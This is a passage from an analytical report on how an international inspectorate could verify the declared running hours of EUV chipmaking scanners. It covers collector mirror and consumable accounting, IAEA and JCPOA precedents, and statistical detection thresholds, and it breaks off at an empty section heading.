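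But ASML is unusually well placed to resist pressure from customers, because they cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else and its production for 2027 is nearly sold out. It would also risk its export licences and much of its business if it helped a customer deceive an international inspectorate. An active cover-up is therefore less likely than a failure to follow up small discrepancies. An agreement could reduce the temptation to overlook discrepancies by requiring ASML to hand over the same records for every machine, so that its staff would not have to decide which customers looked suspicious.

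Customers would still have reason to object, because a competitor could learn from wafer counts and breakdowns how much a chipmaker produces and how well its process works. ASML describes Alameda as careful with customers' sensitive information, and ASML's contracts presumably limit what it can disclose. The agreement would need a law or a contract clause that let ASML report to the inspectorate. The reports could include dates, serial numbers and pulse totals, and leave out product names and process settings.

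A host outside the Western alliance might also suspect that ASML's reports served the Dutch or American government. The Netherlands decides whether ASML may export its controlled machines, and the United States has considerable influence too. Shah and colleagues report that in April 2026 Washington proposed a law that would require its allies to match American export controls, and the text named ASML's equipment. In June, US officials also doubted ASML's word. An inspectorate should therefore expect one side or the other to dispute anything ASML asserts without evidence.

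It could instead ask for original documents and compare them with records that others keep. An engineer's work order should match the fab's entry log, a visiting specialist's airline ticket and the delivery note for the part. Local staff are a weak point because some may be citizens of the host country and vulnerable to pressure from its government. If local teams resolve 95% of issues, most work orders will depend on them. The remaining cases involve colleagues elsewhere, who may keep their own notes on the fault. Shipments from abroad are even harder for a host to conceal, because the warehouse, the freight company and the customs office each have a record of them.

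## How would an inspectorate keep the parts accounts?

Shipping records show how many new parts have reached a fab, but some of those parts may still be on a shelf. To work out how many the fab has used, an inspectorate also has to count the stock. The calculation is the parts balance:

parts consumed = opening stock + receipts − closing stock − unused returns

A part counts as consumed once engineers fit it to a machine. Unused returns are new parts that the fab sends back, for example because it ordered too many.

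### A year of collector mirrors

Suppose a fab has ten EUV scanners and declares 2,000 hours of firing for each, or 20,000 hours in total. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 3,600 Gp. If the mirrors lose 0.05% of their reflectivity per gigapulse, as in 2021, and the fab replaces them at a 20% loss, each one lasts 400 Gp. The fab should therefore use nine mirrors in the year. Its accounts might look like this:

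| Entry | Mirrors |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 4 |
| Receipts during the year | +12 |
| Closing stock, 31 December | −5 |
| Unused returns | −2 |
| Consumed | 9 |

The accounts match the declaration. An inspectorate that counted only deliveries would see 12 mirrors, enough for about 26,700 hours, and would wrongly suspect 1.3 times the declared running hours.

The balance leaves out wear on the ten mirrors inside the scanners. If their average loss of reflectivity rose from 8% at the start of the year to 12% at the end, the ten together would have 40 percentage points of extra wear, which would take 800 Gp, or about 4,400 hours of firing. The fab would then have an overrun of 1.2 even though it used exactly nine mirrors. Inspectors would need to measure the installed mirrors at the start and end of the year, as well as the ones that engineers removed.

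### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its central measure is "material unaccounted for", which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that is physically there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

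In the mirror example, the increases are the 12 mirrors received. The decreases are the nine that the host reports fitting and the two it returned. The books therefore show a closing stock of five. If inspectors find only three on the shelf, two are unaccounted for. If the host had fitted them secretly and worn them out, they would have lasted for about 4,400 hours of firing.

For items that inspectors can count, the IAEA expects no difference between the records and the count, and it investigates any it finds. For powders, liquids and gases it expects small differences, because no measurement is perfect. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and 25% at a separate waste store. Inspectors can count mirrors and droplet generators, so a single missing one would justify a question. They would have to allow larger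 differences for tin, especially the tin stuck to the vessel walls.

The IAEA also compares the sender's report of a shipment with the receiver's. Every three months, it sends countries a list of international transfers for which it has found only one side's report. An inspectorate could compare ASML's exports with the host's receipts in the same way.

But a host can account for every part and still run a machine for more hours than it declared. If it openly fitted 18 mirrors, none would be missing, and the inspectorate would discover the overrun only by comparing the 18 with the nine that the declared hours should have required.

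### Controls on the parts

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is a useful model because it controlled equipment as well as uranium. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed and sometimes break. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, its main plant, for ten years, so it needed a way to let Iran replace broken machines without increasing the total.

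The accounts have to start with a baseline count. Under the JCPOA's *Annex I*, Iran had to list all its rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and its bellows, which are flexible rotor parts. The IAEA could then count and number them, including those already inside machines. For scanners, the baseline would cover mirrors in storerooms, machines and repair workshops, and record how worn each one was. Because a host might leave some out, the inspectorate could check the baseline against the number of mirrors ASML had ever sent to the country, minus the number that had come back.

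Serial numbers stop the host from presenting the same mirror twice, provided nobody can move the number to another mirror. The IAEA identifies some of its seals by an ID number and unique markings on the body. Inspectors could similarly photograph fine scratches or machining marks on the back of each mirror.

Spare mirrors would go into sealed storage. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not lock it. The IAEA's electronic seals also log each opening and closing, so inspectors could compare the log with the dates of mirror swaps. They would also have to examine the whole container, since a host could leave the seal intact and take a mirror out through the back.

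The JCPOA's most useful rule for parts accounting was one-for-one exchange. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under continuous monitoring and could use them only to replace failed or damaged machines of the same type. The IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed the old machine. Under a similar rule, a fab would get a new mirror only when it handed over a worn one.

Iran could also resume making the basic centrifuge model if its spare stock fell to 500 or below, but only up to its average monthly failure rate and without exceeding 500 spares. An inspectorate could similarly ration parts by their wear rate. The fab in the example would be entitled to nine mirrors a year, plus a margin for early failures, and would have to explain why it needed any more. A host would find it harder to build up a secret surplus under this rule than under a yearly count.

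In an emergency, the fab could break the seal on the store and take a spare, as long as it reported this immediately and then handed over the old mirror. The IAEA already requires prompt notice when someone has to break one of its seals.

Finally, the inspectorate would need custody of worn mirrors until it had measured them. ASML reuses most returned parts, so long delays might leave fabs short of parts. Inspectors could measure each mirror's reflectivity within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and keep only the suspicious ones longer.

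If the host could make its own parts, their production would need controls too. Under its nuclear deal, Iran had to declare the machines that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows and let the IAEA monitor them continuously. Inspectors also had to check that new tubes and bellows matched the designs in the deal (IAEA 2025). A similar check on mirrors could catch a coating change that made them last longer.

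All these controls depend on continuous monitoring. Iran began to abandon its commitments in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, and stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making and had in stock, and it cannot restore that knowledge, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). If monitoring of a fab lapsed for a year, inspectors could afterwards count the mirrors the host showed them, but they would not know how many had arrived and worn out during the lapse.

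### Reading a reactor's past from its graphite

For some nuclear reactors, inspectors can make up for missing records by examining a part that stays in place. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, explains how to estimate the total plutonium a reactor has made without detailed knowledge of its operating history.

The method applies to reactors that use graphite to slow down neutrons. Operators replace the fuel often, but the graphite stays for the reactor's whole life. The number of neutrons that have passed through the graphite is proportional to the number of atoms that have split in the fuel, and that number indicates how much plutonium the fuel has produced.

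Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Boron comes in two stable forms, or isotopes. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons much more readily than boron-11, so it disappears faster. A simple approximation is

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here R is the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, R₀ is the natural ratio of about 0.25, Φ is the total number of neutrons per square centimetre, and σ is a constant that describes how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. If a certain amount of running halves the natural ratio, the same amount again reduces it to a quarter of its natural value.

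With an isotope ratio, researchers don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the natural ratio is already known. In heavily used reactors, too little boron-10 may remain for this, so researchers can instead measure titanium, whose isotopes change more slowly.

To apply the method, engineers cut samples about one centimetre wide and two centimetres long from the fuel channel walls. A laboratory cleans the samples and measures their isotope ratios. A computer model converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium made near that point, and a statistical fit extends the results to the whole core.

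Researchers tried this in a blind test at the Trawsfynydd reactor in Wales, using titanium from 90 places in the core. Their estimate agreed, within the stated uncertainty, with the operator's figure from fuel reprocessing records. Gesh considers the method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the ratios in the required way.

### Does a scanner have a similar part?

No permanent part of a scanner seems to offer an equally good record. EUV light has far too little energy to change one isotope into another. The nearest equivalent may be the glass or ceramic under the mirrors that project the pattern onto the wafer. Fabs replace the collector regularly, but van Kampen notes that EUV mirrors in general must stay reflective for many years while the light breaks bonds in the coating and the material underneath.

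Some of this damage makes the material denser, so the surface should sink slightly where the light hits. An inspector might be able to compare the exposed area with the unexposed edge of the same mirror. The edge would serve as a baseline, as the natural isotope ratio does for graphite. Light reaches these mirrors after reflecting off the reticle, so the change should follow wafer exposures more closely than it follows source pulses.

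Unfortunately for an inspectorate, mirror makers try to prevent this change because it distorts the image. In *Substrates and Mirrors for EUV Microlithography, and Methods for Producing Them*, Clauss and Weiser (2012) propose treating the material in advance with ions or electrons, which makes a surface layer up to five micrometres deep about 2% denser than the rest. Weiss, Kerwien and colleagues, in a patent application from the optics maker Carl Zeiss SMT, describe protecting the material with an extra layer or a densified surface.

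Different mirrors in one machine may also change by different amounts. Schicketanz, Rennon and Mann, in *Projection objective for a microlithographic EUV projection exposure apparatus*, describe a design in which one mirror's material compacts less than another's would after the same exposure. An inspectorate would therefore need a separate calibration for each mirror, and none seems to be public. Taking the optics apart to measure them could also damage some of the most delicate parts of the scanner.

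An agreement could instead have ASML add a small piece of untreated glass where stray EUV light would hit it, to record exposure much as radiation workers' badges do. The glass would need a seal and a unique marking, because the host might cover or replace it. Someone would first have to show that the light changes the glass enough to measure.

### Why a mirror is not like plutonium

In nuclear accountancy, inspectors track the dangerous material itself. A few missing kilograms of plutonium are a serious concern wherever they have gone, because someone could use them in a bomb. A missing mirror matters only because a scanner may have used it to make undeclared chips, and it might equally have broken in a storeroom.

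An inspectorate therefore has to convert mirrors into hours, and even perfect bookkeeping cannot remove the uncertainty about how fast they wear.

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface with a clean cloth and find tiny particles that reveal undeclared work. Traces of tin in a fab that openly owns EUV scanners would not reveal undeclared work.

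The comparison with Iran's centrifuges is closer but also limited. The JCPOA restricted how many centrifuges Iran installed, and replacing centrifuges one for one keeps that number the same however long each machine runs. The deal also set a 300-kilogram limit on the enriched uranium that the centrifuges produced, which the IAEA could measure directly. The equivalent for a fab would be counting wafers or finished chips. Parts accounts are most useful as a check on those counts, or as a substitute where the host will not allow them.

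### What happens when the numbers disagree?

Suppose the fab's balance shows that it consumed 12 mirrors instead of nine. At 400 Gp each, those mirrors suggest 26,700 hours of running and an overrun of 1.3. If the difference is too large to be chance, the inspectorate would send the host the figures in writing and ask for an explanation.

The IAEA calls an inconsistency in the records a discrepancy, and recognises that it may have an innocent cause. It reserves the term "anomaly" for more serious conditions, such as a significant difference in stock, tampering with equipment or a refusal to let inspectors in. A fab might use extra mirrors for several innocent reasons, and inspectors could check each one.

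| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A mirror failed early | A visible defect, little other wear, or similar faults in the same batch |
| Tin contaminated a mirror | Loss of reflectivity in spots, and a matching service record |
| Engineers used mirrors in a trial | Advance notice of the trial, test wafers and a record of the settings |

Measuring the worn mirrors could show whether the explanations are true. Suppose eight of the 12 had each lost 20% of their reflectivity, and one with a faulty coating had lost 3%. Another had lost 5% evenly across its surface and much more where tin had dripped on it, and the two from engineering trials had lost 6% each. Ignoring the tin spots, the losses total 180 percentage points, which is what 20,000 hours should cause. If all 12 had lost 20% evenly, the total would be 240 points and the explanations would be wrong.

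If the host's answers were not good enough, inspectors would need access. The JCPOA set deadlines for access to undeclared sites, under which the whole process could take 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the original request to agree on a solution. A commission of the parties then had up to seven days to advise on what to do, if necessary by a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran had three more days to comply.

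That would be too slow for a mirror, which engineers can swap in as little as eight hours. Inspectors at a declared fab should have faster access, as the IAEA did at Natanz, where it could ask to visit daily. They could also seal the parts as soon as they sent the query. The IAEA sometimes uses seals to "freeze" nuclear material until inspectors can measure it. On a machine with a separate door for the collector mirror, a seal on that door would keep the mirror in place while the scanner kept running.

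The inspectorate would then report its findings. The IAEA usually sends a country a preliminary statement within 60 days of an inspection and gives its conclusions separately, after closing the accounts for the period. An inspectorate could also distinguish "unexplained" from "in breach", since an unexplained mirror is weaker evidence than a mirror, a work order and an electricity record that all indicate the same overrun. The agreement could treat any mirror that the host could not show to inspectors as having been used for its full life, which would give hosts a good reason to keep the pieces of broken mirrors.

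Even clear procedures cannot force a country to cooperate. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An agreement on scanners could make the supply of new mirrors conditional on inspectors' access, so a host that shut them out would eventually run short of parts.

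### Protecting commercial data

A competitor could learn a lot about a fab's business from its parts accounts, as it could from service records. From the nine mirrors in the example, it could estimate 20,000 hours of firing. At a 60% duty cycle and 150 wafers an hour, that is about five million wafer exposures, or 250,000 finished wafers if each needs 20 exposures.

Harack and colleagues describe a broader tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a country fears that the information needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure. Under the JCPOA, the IAEA was to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. An inspectorate would need a similar duty, with penalties for leaks. The accounts could leave out product names, as with ASML's service reports. The inspectorate could also tell other governments whether a fab's use was consistent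 with its declaration, without publishing the number of mirrors.

Another IAEA technique could help. Some nuclear plants submit operating data almost immediately to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors check it on short-notice visits. A fab could report each mirror movement in the same way, before it knew when inspectors would come. If that revealed too much, it could instead submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The records would stay in the fab, and inspectors would ask to see only those for days they picked at random.

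ASML also has secrets to protect, because a worn mirror still contains the design of its coating. Inspectors could keep returned mirrors in containers sealed by both themselves and ASML, and open the containers only with both parties present. For most mirrors, they would only need to measure the reflectivity, which would not require cutting into the coating.

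## How large an overrun would the parts record reveal?

An honest fab can use more mirrors than expected because a few fail early. The inspectorate therefore has to decide how many extra replacements justify a query. With a lower number, it will detect more real overruns but also accuse more honest hosts.

The smallest overrun the parts record could reveal depends on how many parts can be counted, how much their lives vary and how accurate the estimate of their average life is. Counting parts from more machines reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct an error in that estimate.

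### Testing one machine

The starting point is the number of parts that a given amount of use should consume:

expected replacements = pulses fired ÷ mean life in pulses

Suppose a scanner declares 2,000 hours of firing a year, or 3,000 hours over 18 months. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 540 Gp. If a mirror lasts 200 Gp on average, the scanner should use 2.7 mirrors. If it really fired for 6,000 hours, an overrun of 2, it should use 5.4. (The period has to be longer than a year because 6,000 hours of firing take about 10,000 hours of production at a 60% duty cycle.)

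The 200 Gp mirror life is only an illustration. In 2021, Chen reported a 10% loss of reflectivity at that point, and many fabs now keep their mirrors for longer.

No scanner can use exactly 2.7 mirrors, so the inspectorate also needs to know how far the real number might stray from the average. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which treats a replacement as equally likely at every pulse, however worn the mirror is. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly n replacements is

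P(n) = e^(−m) × mⁿ ÷ n!

Any rule for raising a query has a false alarm probability, which is the chance that an honest host triggers it, and a detection probability, which is the chance that a host with a given overrun triggers it.

| Query the host at | False alarm probability | Detection probability, overrun of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more mirrors | 14% | 63% |
| 6 or more | 6% | 45% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 30% |

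None of these rules is very good. If the inspectorate queries hosts that use six or more mirrors, it will miss more than half of those that double their hours.

An agreement would have to set targets for the probabilities of detection and false alarm. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers proposed figures in 1977 for the amount of missing material that matters, the time allowed to detect it, and both probabilities. The figures were provisional guidelines, not requirements. For scanners, the size of the overrun would replace the amount of missing material.

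### Testing ten machines

Ten such scanners should use 27 mirrors in 18 months, or 54 if the host doubles the hours on all of them. If the inspectorate raises a query at 37 or more mirrors, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the doubling is over 99%.

The test improves as the average count rises because the typical random variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average. For an average of 2.7 mirrors, the variation is 1.6 mirrors, or 61% of the average. For an average of 27, it is 5.2 mirrors, or 19%.

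With ten machines, the inspectorate can also set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, which become more likely as it repeats the test. An honest fab that faced a 4% false alarm probability in each of ten periods would have a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 43 mirrors, about three standard deviations above the average, would lower the false alarm probability to 0.3% per period and still detect about 95% of hosts that doubled their hours. The inspectorate could ask questions when a host exceeded the lower threshold and demand access when it exceeded the higher one.

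Pooling works less well if the host cheats on only one machine. If one of the ten doubles its hours, the expected total rises from 27 to 29.7, and the chance of reaching 37 is only 11%. The inspectorate should therefore look at individual machines as well as the total. For a limit on chip production, though, the total hours across the ten machines matter more, and in this case they have risen by only 10%.

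Modern mirrors make the test weaker. If a mirror lasts 800 Gp, roughly what a busy scanner fires in a year, the ten machines should use fewer than seven mirrors in 18 months. With a threshold of 12, the probability of a false alarm is again about 4%, but the probability of detecting an overrun of 2 drops to 70%.

### How much do part lives vary?

The Poisson model understates how easily an overrun can be detected when parts wear out steadily. If every mirror lasted exactly 200 Gp, a scanner that fired 540 Gp would use two or three, depending on how worn the first one was. One that fired 1,080 Gp would use five or six. The two ranges don't overlap, so the inspectorate could detect every overrun of 2 on a single machine without false alarms.

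Real parts fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure of their regularity is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the lives divided by their mean. It is 0 for identical lives and 1 in the Poisson model. Over a long period, a result from renewal theory, the mathematics of repeated replacement, gives

variance of the count ≈ mean count × CV²

Halving the CV therefore halves the random variation in the count. The table shows the effect for ten machines that should use 27 mirrors. Each threshold keeps the false alarm rate at about 4%.

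| CV of mirror lives | Threshold | Detection, overrun of 1.2 | Detection, overrun of 1.5 | Detection, overrun of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 62% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 37 | 23% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 1.5 | 41 | 17% | 50% | 89% |

The approximation is a little optimistic for regular parts because it leaves out how worn the installed mirrors were at the start. Accounting for that wear would raise the false alarm probability in the first row to around 6%, unless inspectors had measured those mirrors.

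The best public data on this question come from *Robust Spare Parts Inventory Management* (Kang, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology that uses ASML's records. For one type of machine, Kang calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between successive demands for each component. It was at least 1.1 for 41% of the components and at most 0.9 for 36%. The highest value was 4.75.

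*Robust Data-Driven Sparse Parts Inventory Management Under Uncertain Demand* (Kang, 2025) reports that ASML fitted a Weibull distribution to its parts demand data. The distribution's shape parameter equals one when demand is Poisson. The fitted values centred on one, so parts demand is close to Poisson on average, but many individual parts are far from it.

These figures describe the combined demand from many machines, which can look random even when each part has a regular life. If a thousand machines each need a new part every two years but started at different times, the orders will arrive at almost random intervals. A CV near 1 in the pooled data therefore doesn't show that individual lives vary that much. A CV well above 1 is more worrying because it suggests that demand comes in clusters or that its rate changes over time, though it could also result from having few orders to analyse.

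An inspectorate would need to know how many pulses each collector mirror had received when engineers removed it. No such data seem to be public, although ASML could probably compile them from its service records.

*Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) describes how engineers replace the collector mirror once its reflectance drops below a critical value. If wear is steady and that value is fixed, mirrors should have similar lifetimes, although dripping tin can spoil one early.

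A few such accidents would account for most of the variation. Suppose nine in ten mirrors last 200 Gp, give or take 10%, and one in ten fails at 50 Gp. The CV is then 0.26, compared with 0.1 without the early failures. Inspectors could make the test more sensitive by examining failed mirrors and excluding those with obvious tin damage.

### The error that more data does not remove

This section has so far assumed that the inspectorate knows the true mean life. In practice it has only an estimate, and any error in that estimate biases the results for every machine in the same direction. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) treats random and systematic errors separately because random errors partly cancel when inspectors add up many measurements, and systematic errors do not.

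The inspectorate would estimate the overrun as

estimated overrun = replacements × assumed mean life ÷ declared pulses

If the assumed life is 20% too long, the estimated overrun is 20% too high, however many replacements there are. The table combines a 20% uncertainty in the mean life with the random variation in a Poisson count.

| Expected replacements | Random uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
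|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 61% | 64% |
| 27 | 19% | 28% |
| 270 | 6% | 21% |
| 2,700 | 2% | 20% |

Counting more than a few hundred replacements barely helps, because the mirrors' mean life remains uncertain. An overrun of 1.2 would be no larger than that uncertainty, however many mirrors inspectors counted.

A dishonest host can make matters worse by swapping its mirrors later, which lengthens their mean life. Periodic cleaning, which *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* describes as necessary to keep reflectivity acceptable, could lengthen it too.

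Suppose the ten scanners fire 10,800 Gp instead of the declared 5,400, and the host keeps each mirror for 400 Gp instead of 200. The host then uses 27 mirrors, the number the inspectorate expects. The detection probability is 4%, the same as the false alarm probability, so the test cannot reveal this overrun. More scanners would not help, because with 100 of them both the expected and actual number of mirrors would be 270.

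The inspectorate could allow for this by assuming a range of lives. If it assumes that mirrors last between 200 and 400 Gp, it must set its threshold high enough to avoid flagging an honest host whose mirrors last only 200. It would then have a 95% chance of catching a host whose mirrors last 400 only if the overrun were about 3.5 for ten scanners, or 2.4 for 100. Scanners that declare 2,000 hours of firing can't reach 3.5, because at a 60% duty cycle and 85% availability they can fire for only about 4,400 hours a year. With unlimited data, the required overrun would approach 2 but never fall below it.

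Inspectors can avoid this limit only by measuring something other than the number of replacements, such as the total reflectivity lost. That method also has a systematic error, in the wear rate, but the host can't change that error just by waiting.

### Why overruns of 1.2 and 3 are different problems

A rough formula shows how quickly the task gets harder as the overrun shrinks. For a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 95%,

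expected replacements needed ≈ 2.7 × CV² ÷ (√overrun − 1)²

| Overrun | Replacements needed, CV of 1 | Replacements needed, CV of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 300 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1–2 |

"Replacements needed" means the number expected from the declared hours. The formula is unreliable for the smallest counts, but smaller overruns clearly take many more replacements to detect. Ten scanners that each declare 2,000 hours a year and replace a mirror every 200 Gp should use 18 mirrors a year. They would take less than a year to reach the 16 replacements needed to detect an overrun of 2, and more than 16 years to reach the 300 needed to detect one of 1.2. If their mirrors lasted 800 Gp, detecting the larger overrun would take about three and a half years, and detecting the smaller one would take over 60.

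Parts that wear out faster would make an overrun easier to detect. Fomenkov reported in 2019 that droplet generators lasted 700 hours on average. At that rate, the same ten scanners would use about 48 generators a year if the host stopped the droplets whenever the machines were idle. That would be enough to detect an overrun of 1.5 in just over a year, although current generators probably last longer.

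An overrun of 3 is possible only if a scanner declares less than about 1,500 hours of firing a year. Ten scanners that each declare 1,000 hours a year should use 27 mirrors over three years, or 81 with an overrun of 3. Even if the host doubled the life of its mirrors, it would use about 40, and the inspectorate would have a 73% chance of counting at least 37.

To hide a threefold overrun completely, the host would have to make its mirrors last three times as long or get dozens more from another source. Either would be a substantial operation that could itself be discovered.

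An operator could hide an overrun of 1.2, meaning 1.2 times the declared hours, with almost no effort. A slightly later mirror swap, a cleaner batch of tin or an error in the assumed pulse rate could each change the expected number of mirrors by 20%. The extra output would still be large. If the operator declares 20,000 hours of firing a year across ten scanners, an overrun of 1.2 adds 4,000 hours. At 150 wafers an hour and 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 30,000 finished wafers a year.

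If a 20% overrun would be unacceptable under an agreement, inspectors would therefore need sealed pulse counters, wafer counts or electricity measurements. They could still use parts records to check that those figures were not wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Combining mirrors, tin and pellicles

Mirror replacements depend on pulses, tin use on droplet time, and pellicle use on wafer exposures, so a host that distorts one of them creates a mismatch with the others. The table gives each item's use as a multiple of what the declaration implies.

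| What the host does | Mirrors | Tin | Pellicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declares honestly but leaves droplets on when idle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubles its hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubles its hours and keeps mirrors twice as long | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does the same, with no pellicles on undeclared wafers | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the fourth row, tin and pellicle use would reveal the overrun even though the mirror count would not. But the last row is identical to the second, which describes an honest host with wasteful habits. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to measure the mirrors or weigh the tin in the droplet catcher.

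The inspectorate could also combine the evidence in a rule. Suppose separate tests on mirrors, tin and pellicles each have a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 80%. If the tests were independent, the possible rules would perform as follows:

| Query the host if | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any test is positive | 14% | 99% |
| At least two are positive | 0.7% | 90% |
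| All three are positive | 0.01% | 51% |

Requiring two positive tests improves on relying on one by less than it appears to, because some events affect more than one part. An unstable droplet generator uses tin without making much light, and it may also splash the mirror. Engineers who have opened the source vessel to fix one part may replace another while they are there. Kang notes that a failure in one ASML component can make failures in related components more likely. If the three tests always gave the same result, the two-test rule would be no better than a single test, with 5% false alarms and 80% detection.

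Averaging several indicators also helps less if their errors are correlated. If mirrors, tin and pellicles each give an estimate of the overrun with an uncertainty of 20%, the average of the three has an uncertainty of about 12% if their errors are independent, but 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more indicators with the same correlation could never reduce the uncertainty below 14%.

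Pellicles are probably the most independent of the three, because they sit far from the tin and the plasma. But their published lifetimes are the least consistent, so the inspectorate would have to give pellicles little weight until it had measured how long they last in the fab concerned.

The host is also a shared cause. If it controls the stores of both mirrors and tin, it can falsify both accounts, so their agreement proves little. Agreement between a mirror count from ASML and a tin weight taken by inspectors would be more convincing.

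### When a new design changes the baseline

Manufacturers try to make parts last longer, especially those that fail often, and each improvement makes the inspectorate's estimate of mean life out of date. If a new mirror lasts 400 Gp and the inspectorate still assumes 200, an honest host will appear to have run its scanners for half the declared time, and a host with an overrun of 2 will appear honest.

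*Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) shows how large such a change can be. After ASML redesigned one component, its failure rate fell from 0.16 to 0.02 per machine per year, an eightfold improvement, though these figures are normalised and not the real ones.

Old and new versions of a part can also stay in use together for years. On average, only 14% of customers agreed to replace the old part before it failed. In the model, 100 machines would have 160 failures in ten years if they kept using the old version, and 90 if they received the new version only when the old part failed.

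On the same assumptions, the failure rate would fall from 16 a year at the start to about 8 after five years. If failures depend on use, a host that then doubled its hours would have around 15 failures the next year, close to the number the inspectorate originally expected. The inspectorate should therefore record the version of every part engineers fit and calculate a separate expected life for each version.

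Changes to the EUV source also affect the estimate. If the inspectorate assumed 50,000 pulses a second for one of ASML's latest sources, which fire 60,000, it would expect too few replacement mirrors, and an honest host would appear to have an overrun of 1.2. Tin use could help reveal the mistake, because it hardly depends on the pulse rate. More powerful sources might also change the wear per pulse. Van Gerven puts ASML's strongest current source at 600 watts, well over twice the power of the sources used to derive the 2019 wear rates.

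Waiting for enough replacements to calculate a new average could take decades. If part lives vary as much as in the Poisson model, the inspectorate needs about 100 replacements to know the mean life to within 10%. Kang found that for one type of ASML machine, over 80% of the components had an average demand of fewer than three a year during the first three years. At three a year, 100 replacements would take 33 years.

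Kang's solution for ASML's warehouses starts with a failure rate estimated by reliability engineers and gives it less weight as real demand data accumulate. An inspectorate could do the same, starting with ASML's estimate for a new mirror and checking it with short supervised runs.

The inspectorate should not estimate a part's mean life from the host's own declarations. Suppose a host has had an overrun of 2 from the beginning. Its mirrors last 200 Gp, but its records show a replacement after every 100 declared Gp. An inspectorate that accepted 100 Gp as the mean life would find the host's accounts consistent for as long as the host kept cheating at the same rate.

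Missing records cause the opposite error. The master's thesis *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems* describes how ASML has trouble estimating the remaining life of wafer tables, the parts that hold the wafer during exposure. ASML does not see every replacement on some older DUV machines, because customers may use other suppliers or depart from the standard procedure after a swap. If ASML saw only half of the replacements, it would estimate that the tables last twice as long as they do. An honest fab that reported every replacement would then appear to have an overrun of 2.

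## Could a host hide extra use with stockpiled or longer-lasting parts?

The parts balance works only if inspectors know what the host owned when the accounting began and roughly how long each part lasts. A host could secretly stockpile parts before the agreement took effect. It could also make its parts last longer than inspectors expect, or take parts from idle machines.

### How many spare parts would the host need?

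The fab in the earlier example has ten EUV scanners and declares 2,000 hours of firing a year for each. To reach an overrun of 2, it needs enough parts for another 20,000 hours, or 3,600 Gp. The number of mirrors it needs depends on how long each one lasts, and published figures differ by a factor of ten. Fabs typically swapped mirrors after 100 Gp on older machines, while Panici and Ruzic report that developers had only just begun to reach the industry's target of 1,000 Gp with 250-watt sources.

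Droplets probably keep flowing during the short pauses between exposures, so at a 60% duty cycle the droplet generators would have to run for about 33,000 extra hours.

| Part | Assumed life | Extra parts for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, typical swap on older machines | 100 Gp | 36 |
| Mirror, 10% loss at the 2021 wear rate | 200 Gp | 18 |
| Mirror, 20% loss at the 2021 wear rate | 400 Gp | 9 |
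| Mirror, estimate for a 500-watt source | 625 Gp | 6 |
| Mirror, industry target | 1,000 Gp | 4 |
| Droplet generator, 2019 average | 700 hours | 48 |
| Droplet generator, better 2019 figure | 1,000 hours | 33 |

On the 2019 figures, droplet generators would have been harder to stockpile than mirrors, though current ones probably last longer.

Lifetimes quoted in months are no use for this calculation. Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013), in *LPP collector mirrors*, report that the longest-lived collector in the field had lasted about 11 months but received only about 120 billion pulses (120 Gp). At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about four weeks of continuous light.

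The stock would be easy to store. A collector weighs over 40 kilograms, but nine of them would still fit in a small room.

### Would the orders stand out?

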